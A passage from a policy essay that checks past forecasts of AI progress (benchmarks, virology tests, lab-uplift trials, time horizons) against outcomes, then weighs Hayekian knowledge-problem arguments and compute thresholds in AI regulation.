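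Levermore also checked for bias by moving all the dates in the same direction and scoring them again.

| Researchers' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Moving the researchers' predicted dates earlier made their score worse, which suggests they had not consistently expected milestones too late. In early 2023, their forecasts showed no obvious bias for a legislator to correct.

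Levermore's scoring was rough. His 90 percent interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15, because many of the tasks were open to interpretation. He also rounded probabilities down. The researchers gave AI a 10 percent chance of meeting the Python coding milestone within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, and he scored their forecast at five and a half years as 10 percent. AI had met the milestone by then, so the penalty was 0.81. Interpolating linearly between the two points would have given 24 percent and a penalty of 0.57.

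The wording of the questions also changed the answers. Researchers said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5 percent. A legislator who quotes "the expert forecast" may therefore be quoting a figure that depends on how the question happened to be worded.

### Test scores after 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to compare superforecasters with experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

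Four of the outcomes concerned AI tests. Three involved MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth outcome was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
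|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. But all four results probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. The results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people had paid little attention to language models.

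The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasters expected too little of software but too much of industrial plants, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors. This pattern fits the older finding by Albright and by Kott and Perconti that forecasts about information technology and about physical technology have very different records.

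Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat trend extrapolation, or even a forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. For the AI tests, "no change" would have been a very poor forecast. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

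One purpose of the tournament was to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold a particular view of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero. However, each person's accuracy score was based on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so it is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise could hide a modest correlation. For now, a regulator can't settle the dispute about catastrophic risk by deferring to the forecasters with the best short-run records.

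### Forecasts one year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast several measures for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. The respondents were self-selected, mostly through X or a newsletter, and their views were far from typical. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

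| Test | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Survey respondents were almost exactly right on two tests, moderately too high on one, moderately too low on another, and much too low on Cybench. Their FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced around the time of the survey that its o3 model had scored 24 percent, and many respondents could start from that figure. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. Others judged by how hard the test seemed and ignored how fast scores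 were rising.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-run view was right.

The forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasts were too low again the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent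 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though on only three questions. Respondents also doubted that a model could help people with only basic training create CBRN weapons, or help experts invent new ones. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong about people with basic training but right about experts.

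By contrast, they expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

### Virology tests and laboratory work

The largest error concerned biological risk, the subject that most worries safety regulators. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would reach several abilities and how each would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

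The median respondent expected AI to match the best team of virologists on the test after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the same test to the virologists and to AI models, and found that o3 already matched the best team.

The respondents were partly wrong about what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert virologist on the test. Running the test earlier would have fixed this kind of error, while better long-range forecasting would not. This is probably the best single piece of evidence in the forecasting record for rules that depend on testing.

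The median expert in the survey put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. AI had matched them, so the experts' own figures implied that the risk was five times their baseline. They thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring it back close to the baseline. Yet a later group of forecasters, surveyed after the result was known, gave a median of 0.3 percent for a similar event. The comparison is loose because the groups and the exact definition of the event differed, but it suggests that people don't reliably raise their estimate of the danger when the warning sign they were asked about appears.

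That later group erred in the other direction. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had mid-2025 AI models, in some cases with biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

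| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Only about five novices in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but it would have been very unlikely to miss one as large as the median forecaster expected. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, and they seem to have erred mostly by overestimating how well beginners cope in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

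The 2025 survey and this trial are consistent with each other. Experts underestimated how soon models would answer difficult questions about laboratory work, then overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner do that work. A legislator who had learned only that "experts underestimate AI" would raise the second forecast, which was already too high.

### Longer software tasks

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, provides the most detailed current record of expert AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the project, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Most of its questions concern 2030 or later, so only a few of the forecasts can be scored now.

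In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five-year error comes from GPT-5.2 solving five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

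The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons is firmer evidence. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and a model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

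The experts' figure implies that the horizon, the length of task that models can finish, would double about every seven months. This is close to its average pace from 2019 to 2025, the long-run trend from which they had extrapolated. In November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December, more than twice what it would reach by doubling every seven months.

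The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even with a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours around September 2027. Either the experts expected a marked slowdown, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

Measurement error makes forecasts of AI capabilities hard to score. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for some of those it had guessed how long a person would take. Two forecasts could differ by a factor of ten and both fall within that interval.

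### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs.

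Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, was that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives both figures. Researchers surveyed earlier were further off. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of generating and proving theorems of the highest quality by 2066, although that task also includes coming up with the theorems.

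Scoring the Metaculus forecast as a nine-year error would be unfair, because a median of 2035 is compatible with giving 2026 a chance of several percent, and events that unlikely do happen. The estimate was also partly out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many people on such sites enter a forecast and never update it. Suppose 100 people forecast 2042 in July, and 45 of them switch to 2028 after a breakthrough in October. If the other 55 never log in again, a simple median is still 2042, even though everyone paying attention now forecasts a date 14 years earlier.

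In October, OpenAI announced an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the weaker version already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. The Metaculus estimate had moved in the right direction since July, when it was still in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks people who were keeping up with AI expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

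The problem with LEAP's question is how it defines success. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A problem counts as solved only when the institute recognises the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. It took seven years to recognise the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems it has recognised as solved.

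A proof therefore had to be in print by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he gave that a 2 percent chance after reading the rules. He will almost certainly earn a near-perfect score for 2027 when the question closes, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis a year before the deadline. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters. Those figures mix a forecast about AI with a forecast about a committee, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. The two-year wait may not have started for the Riemann proof, since Alpöge released code and not a conventional paper.

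Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI released a solution to a different one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, within a few months of the date Hassabis had suggested for DeepMind.

The case is also relevant to Abaluck's proposal to let AI models do the forecasting. When asked how likely an effort like Alpöge's was to succeed within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Abaluck's forecasters would have access to a developer's internal research, which would have helped a great deal here. But Claude was also overconfident, and more information wouldn't necessarily fix that.

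### Correcting for a known bias

It is fairly clear that since 2022 most academic researchers, and superforecasters even more so, have expected AI to reach a given test score later than it did. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have also been too low. But *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimate that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as it had described. Todd finds that company leaders were also a little too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

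A correction for past errors therefore has to depend on who is forecasting, and it has to be large enough. In January 2026, Cotra tried to correct for having underestimated progress before. The long-run trend implied that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be a little under 20 hours at the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March she thought even that was much too low.

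Todd made a more thorough correction. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it reached 94 percent in September 2026. He had assumed a rate of progress between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and he had treated every percentage point on a test as equally hard to gain, though a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. After changing his method, he forecast an 80 percent time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, and in October he considered that forecast on track. Todd graded his own forecasts, but others can copy his method.

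Some forecasters have done well over longer periods by taking trends seriously. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed. The essay shows that good five-year forecasts of AI capabilities are possible, but because people remember it for how much of it came true, it is not evidence that a government could have picked out the right forecaster in 2021.

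The size of a correction can also change quickly. By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised their estimate from 65 to 75 percent of the scenario's pace. An event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would take 37 months at 65 percent and 32 months at 75 percent. In early 2023, someone looking for a bias in the 2016 survey would have found none, shortly before the period in which forecasters' predicted dates were most consistently too late.

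For test scores a year or two ahead, legislators can still reasonably assume earlier dates than most experts forecast and extrapolate from the recent pace, with a wide margin on both sides. For practical effects, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, the only evidence so far is one trial with older models, and forecasters overestimated how much those models would help.

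## The knowledge problem in economics

Some opponents of AI regulation think better forecasts would make little difference, because they believe regulators lack the knowledge they need for reasons that have little to do with forecasting skill. They draw on a tradition in economics that goes back to Friedrich Hayek and to Frank Knight, an American economist who wrote about uncertainty in the 1920s.

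The phrase "knowledge problem" now covers several claims: that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, that people can predict complex systems only in outline, that some events have no meaningful probability, and that regulation prevents discoveries nobody will ever hear about. Evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the others, and better forecasting would answer only some of them.

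### Scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning because nobody can give a planner all the facts about people's preferences and the available resources. With those facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic, but they are scattered among individuals. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows what is on the market this week. Statistics are a poor substitute because they lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be decisive.

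Prices coordinate some of the decisions that a planner would otherwise have to make. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, even if they don't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

One could test this claim by comparing decisions made centrally, with good statistics, against decisions made by people on the spot. Forecasting tournaments have limited relevance. They pool scattered knowledge, which is partly why an average forecast usually beats an individual one, but only on questions that somebody has thought to ask. A planner with excellent forecasts would still lack local details, such as which steamer has room.

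Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether an AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and one team of testers can answer it for everyone. But whether a hospital should let software read its scans depends on that hospital's staff, patients and equipment. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed rules on how businesses use AI than against a rule on AI that could help people make weapons.

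It still partly applies in the weapons case, because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and testers may not learn of these prompts until somebody reports them.

### Patterns and details

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) also argued that economists can make only "pattern predictions", which describe the general character of an outcome but not its details. An insurer can ignore the details of individual houses because fires in thousands of unrelated houses average out. An economy has what Hayek called organised complexity, meaning that outcomes also depend on how its parts are connected. Averages are therefore not enough, and nobody can collect all the particular facts.

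Hayek's example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. An observer who knew each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know those things, but anyone who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what sort of moves to expect. He insisted that predictions of this kind are still scientific, because events can prove them wrong.

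The claim would be supported if people forecast general features well and particulars badly. Some of the AI record fits this pattern. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many milestones AI would meet, but their forecasts were much less informative about which ones. However, superforecasters have done well on particular political events a few months ahead, and a bookmaker can offer sensible odds on a game without knowing the condition of each player's heart. Better forecasting is therefore a partial answer to Hayek. It cannot provide certainty about details, but a legislator can do a lot with a well-calibrated probability, such as 30 percent.

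In the lecture, Hayek also complained that economists treat whatever they can measure as important. In his example, they had data linking total demand to employment, so they took demand to be the cause of unemployment. Hayek instead blamed a mismatch between the jobs on offer and the goods people wanted, which nobody could measure. Most economists still think demand matters for unemployment, so his example is now less convincing than his general point.

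People could easily use the principle against compute thresholds, since developers can count FLOP but not danger. It also applies to test scores. The written virology test on which AI matched the experts was much easier to run than the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help.

### Events without probabilities

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six. A champagne maker can count how many bottles burst and treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because no set of past decisions is similar enough. The manufacturer can only make an estimate and then judge how good it is. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, now often called Knightian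 uncertainty.

Knight said the difference between risk and uncertainty was one of degree, because nothing is absolutely unique, though later writers often treat it as a sharp line. He also said that even when no past event resembles the one in question, an observer can estimate a probability from how often the same person's judgments have been right before. Scoring a forecaster is close to this. Suppose a forecaster has given 200 events a 10 percent chance each, and 22 of them happened. That record is a statistical reason to read the forecaster's next 10 percent as about 11 percent, even for a new kind of event.

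That inference assumes the new question resembles the old ones, and Knight thought people judge one another's ability within a fairly definite field.

Catastrophes are a harder case because they are so rare. The biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent without virologist-level AI and 1.5 percent with it. If the risk stayed constant at the lower figure, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 0.997⁵⁰, or about 86 percent. At the higher figure, it would be 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47 percent. Fifty years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and AI would have changed radically in the meantime.

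Whether Knight's claim applies to a given question therefore depends on whether a large enough class of similar cases exists.

### Discoveries that nobody makes

Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, developed the part of the argument about innovation. *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (Kirzner 1982) says that the best-known critics of regulation object to it because free markets produce good results. Economists of the Austrian school, including Hayek and Kirzner, care more about protecting the process by which people discover what is worth producing.

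Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, distinguishes discovery from deliberate search. A company searching for a cheaper battery knows what it lacks, whereas a discovery is a profit opportunity that nobody had suspected until an alert person noticed it. In *Discovery and the Capitalist Process* (1985), Kirzner argues that tariffs, licences and the regulation of banks and airlines keep out people who believe they have found such an opportunity, and that without the prospect of profit the opportunity may go unnoticed.

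Better forecasting cannot answer this objection. A forecasting question has to name an event, and nobody can name a discovery that nobody has suspected.

Researchers can at least count how many new products appear after a rule takes effect. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), cited by Dickinson, studied apps on the Google Play store around the introduction of the EU's data-protection law (GDPR). They found that about a third of existing apps left the market and the number of new apps fell by half. This is good evidence that a broad rule can reduce entry, but the number of missing apps is a rough guide to what they would have been worth.

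A duty to test models above a very high compute threshold should do less damage of this kind, because nearly all entrepreneurs would stay below it. A capability trigger, however, would apply to a start-up that discovers how to produce dangerous skills cheaply. On Kirzner's reasoning, this is a drawback of triggers because it reduces the reward for finding better methods, but for someone worried about weapons, catching that start-up is the main reason to have a trigger.

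### How critics of AI rules use these ideas

Depp's essay for the International Center for Law and Economics responds to an executive order from President Trump that tells federal agencies to develop voluntary frameworks and reporting standards for advanced models. In the debate over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, Depp argues that neither has the knowledge to decide "what AI should become", a position he also took in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*. He adds that even if they did, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control. A summary by Depp's organisation, the Committee for Justice, says he is not asking for a regulatory vacuum.

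A safety rule requires much less knowledge than Depp's phrase suggests. A legislature can require weapons tests without any view on what AI should become, just as it can limit lead in paint without knowing which colours people will want. His argument works well against a government that tries to steer the industry towards particular products. The prediction that oversight will expand concerns political incentives, so perfect expert forecasts of AI would make it neither stronger nor weaker.

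Dickinson applies Hayek in more detail. He argues that to write good rules for driverless cars, legislators would need to understand sensors and software, as well as the road quality, weather and tolerance for risk in each place. Some of this knowledge does not exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, Dickinson did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house. He therefore doubts that more data, or AI itself, will let a legislature collect the knowledge it needs.

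He would leave the work to courts, and describes several ways they could handle an accident that nobody can trace to a particular mistake. They could hold the maker of an AI system liable without proof of fault. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which courts presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally happens only through negligence. In the classic case, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a pedestrian.

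Dickinson also cites a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for everyone, human or machine, who performs the same task. Suppose humans drive 90 percent of all miles and injure four people per million miles, while AI systems drive the other 10 percent and injure two. The average is

*0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8*.

A system that injures three people per million miles would pass. If AI systems later drive 90 percent of the miles at the same injury rates, the average would fall to 2.2 and the same system would fail. The standard becomes stricter as the technology improves, without requiring legislators to predict anything.

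This is a strength of the court-centred view, but it depends on having many similar cases. Courts can compare injury rates for driving because people drive billions of miles. They have no average for an AI-assisted epidemic and no experience to show whether such an event normally results from negligence, so Knight's problem affects judges as well as legislators.

### Whether regulators can learn

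The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that regulators often lack scattered information, but he thinks they can get much of it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* (2015), quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem, he recommends inviting public comment on draft rules, reviewing the effects of old rules, and running experiments, especially randomised trials. He also argues that statistics can take account of time and place, and calls Hayek's claim to the contrary a "mystification", at least when applied to regulation.

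The laboratory trial with novices supports Sunstein's argument about experiments. Within weeks, its organisers learned something that experts had forecast badly, without needing to know the circumstances of millions of people. However, the results applied to mid-2025 models. Dickinson cites a warning from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US Federal Trade Commissioner, that what regulators learn about a changing industry soon becomes outdated.

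The blog Knowledge Problem argues, in reply to Sunstein, that government gets weak feedback. Customers can leave a restaurant they dislike, but drivers have to go back to the licensing office even if they dislike it. Sunstein's reforms check regulation from outside and do little to help an agency learn from day to day. The blog also notes that Sunstein admits statistics are inadequate for some purposes without saying which ones. This criticism seems fair, because his reforms suit questions that an experiment can settle but help less with what people will want from a technology they have not yet used.

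Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee accept more of Hayek than Sunstein does, and dispute the conclusion. *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) summarises their article. They agree that public comment can gather scattered information, but say it cannot gather information that does not exist yet, such as how companies will respond to a rule or what somebody will invent next year. Since agencies will never have certainty, Kiesling and Lee want them to act without it and write rules expecting to correct them. Their suggestions include expiry dates, pilot programmes, and clauses that bring a rule into force only when a stated condition is met, as a capability trigger does.

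Their example is electric-vehicle charging in the United States. Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers, California divides the work between utilities and private operators, and Florida let utilities build networks before reversing course in 2024. Each state can learn from the others. The example suits AI in hiring or medicine fairly well, since a bad rule in one state does most of its harm there. It is a poor fit for weapons, because a pathogen made under one state's lax rule would spread beyond that state, so no legislature could treat the result as a local trial.

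### What developers know

Dickinson thinks the most relevant facts, such as how users behave and how companies adjust their systems, are held inside AI companies and are hard to pass on to regulators. Hayek's argument does not necessarily favour letting developers regulate themselves, however, because he was defending decisions spread over many competing people. He described handing planning to organised industries as a halfway house that amounts to monopoly.

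The economist Daron Acemoglu builds on this in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. He thinks Hayek made a case for decentralisation that people have mistaken for a case against all regulation. Acemoglu argues that AI may concentrate information, because a few companies control the data and much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Governments might then have to regulate to keep knowledge decentralised.

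*The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) criticises another of Acemoglu's essays on Hayekian grounds. It argues that no central authority could manage the global production chain behind AI, with its many interdependent parts. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Acemoglu's point about concentration. A government can prevent one company from dominating an industry without managing its supply chain. More companies compete to build leading models now than in 2023, which weakens Acemoglu's case somewhat, although the number is still small.

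Developers also know less than people in this debate tend to assume. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, writes that even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. She counts 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act and 101 in a 2023 US executive order, and objects that both assume companies can identify the risks in advance. Developers know their training plans and internal test results before anyone else, but not what millions of users will do with a model. The programmers in METR's trial could not tell whether AI had sped up their own work.

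A regulator therefore needs some information from developers, and Dickinson warns about what they may want in return. He says California wrote its 2018 privacy law in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists. The state itself expected that small companies would probably bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. He grants that the law gave users meaningful new rights.

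Dickinson also says that dominant companies like to present their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. This is a reason for some suspicion of capability triggers, because the leading developers already use them and have staff who run the tests. A smaller competitor would have to build or buy that expertise, whereas any developer can add up its FLOP.

### Ignorance as a reason to do nothing

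Dickinson asks whether laws against deceptive political deepfakes do more good by preventing deception than harm by discouraging parody, and answers that no one knows. If he is right, this uncertainty is no more a reason to reject such a law than to pass one. His case for waiting therefore depends on a further premise, that statutes are hard to repeal, so a mistaken law lasts longer than a mistaken decision to wait.

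That is plausible for deepfakes, where courts can act on individual complaints and a legislature can return to the subject later. It is much less convincing for an epidemic, because a bad statute is easier to reverse than a million deaths. But people who want early rules must also give some reason to think that AI raises the risk and that the proposed rule would lower it. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough, it would justify restrictions on almost any technology.

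Dickinson also borrows a warning from the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticised people for comparing imperfect institutions with an ideal that nobody can achieve. Dickinson applies it to statutes, which legislators imagine in the hands of wise and impartial officials. It applies equally to people who prefer the courts. They should compare real agencies with real courts, which act only after somebody sues and may take years to decide.

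### Rules known in advance

Hayek's doubts about planners seem to support capability triggers, because a trigger takes effect only after a capability is observed, but his views on law support fixed thresholds. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he argued that governments should act under rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their powers. In his later book *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, which Dickinson quotes, he added that such rules should be the same for whole classes of people and apply to an unknown number of future cases.

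A compute threshold is predictable, since developers know before training whether it covers them, and it gives officials little room to favour one company over another. It is less general if everyone knows, when the legislature votes, which five or six companies it covers.

The effect of a capability trigger depends heavily on who interprets the tests. If a duty began when a model gave novices "substantial" help with a biological weapon, one official in 2025 could have cited the virology test as evidence that the duty had begun, while another could have cited the laboratory trial as evidence that it had not. A rule this loose raises Dickinson's worry about selective enforcement, that officials may choose a target first and look for a violation afterwards.

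Drafters can remove most of that discretion and make a trigger more predictable by naming the test, the pass mark and the tester in the law. But the more predictable they make it, the more they rely on a guess that the test will still measure the danger several years later, which is the kind of forecast that triggers were supposed to make unnecessary.

Howell would accept more discretion for regulators. She reads Knight as showing that decisions under real uncertainty require judgment and experience, so she wants regulators who understand the industries they oversee as well as the technology. Hayek's followers would object that this gives officials the power he distrusted. Courts face the same difficulty, since a developer sued under a duty of reasonable care may not learn what the duty required until the case ends.

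## Compute thresholds and the forecasts built into them

Compute thresholds may be predictable for developers, but each one works only while certain assumptions about AI hold. Legislators and officials chose the main thresholds between 2023 and 2025, so some of those assumptions can now be checked against events.

### Counting the computation in a training run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments chose computation rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need physical sites and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and people can count the operations. Developers can also estimate the total before training starts.

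The standard estimate uses the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

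*6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP*.

That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of California's 10²⁶. With 160 billion parameters, the same run would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall just below the EU's threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

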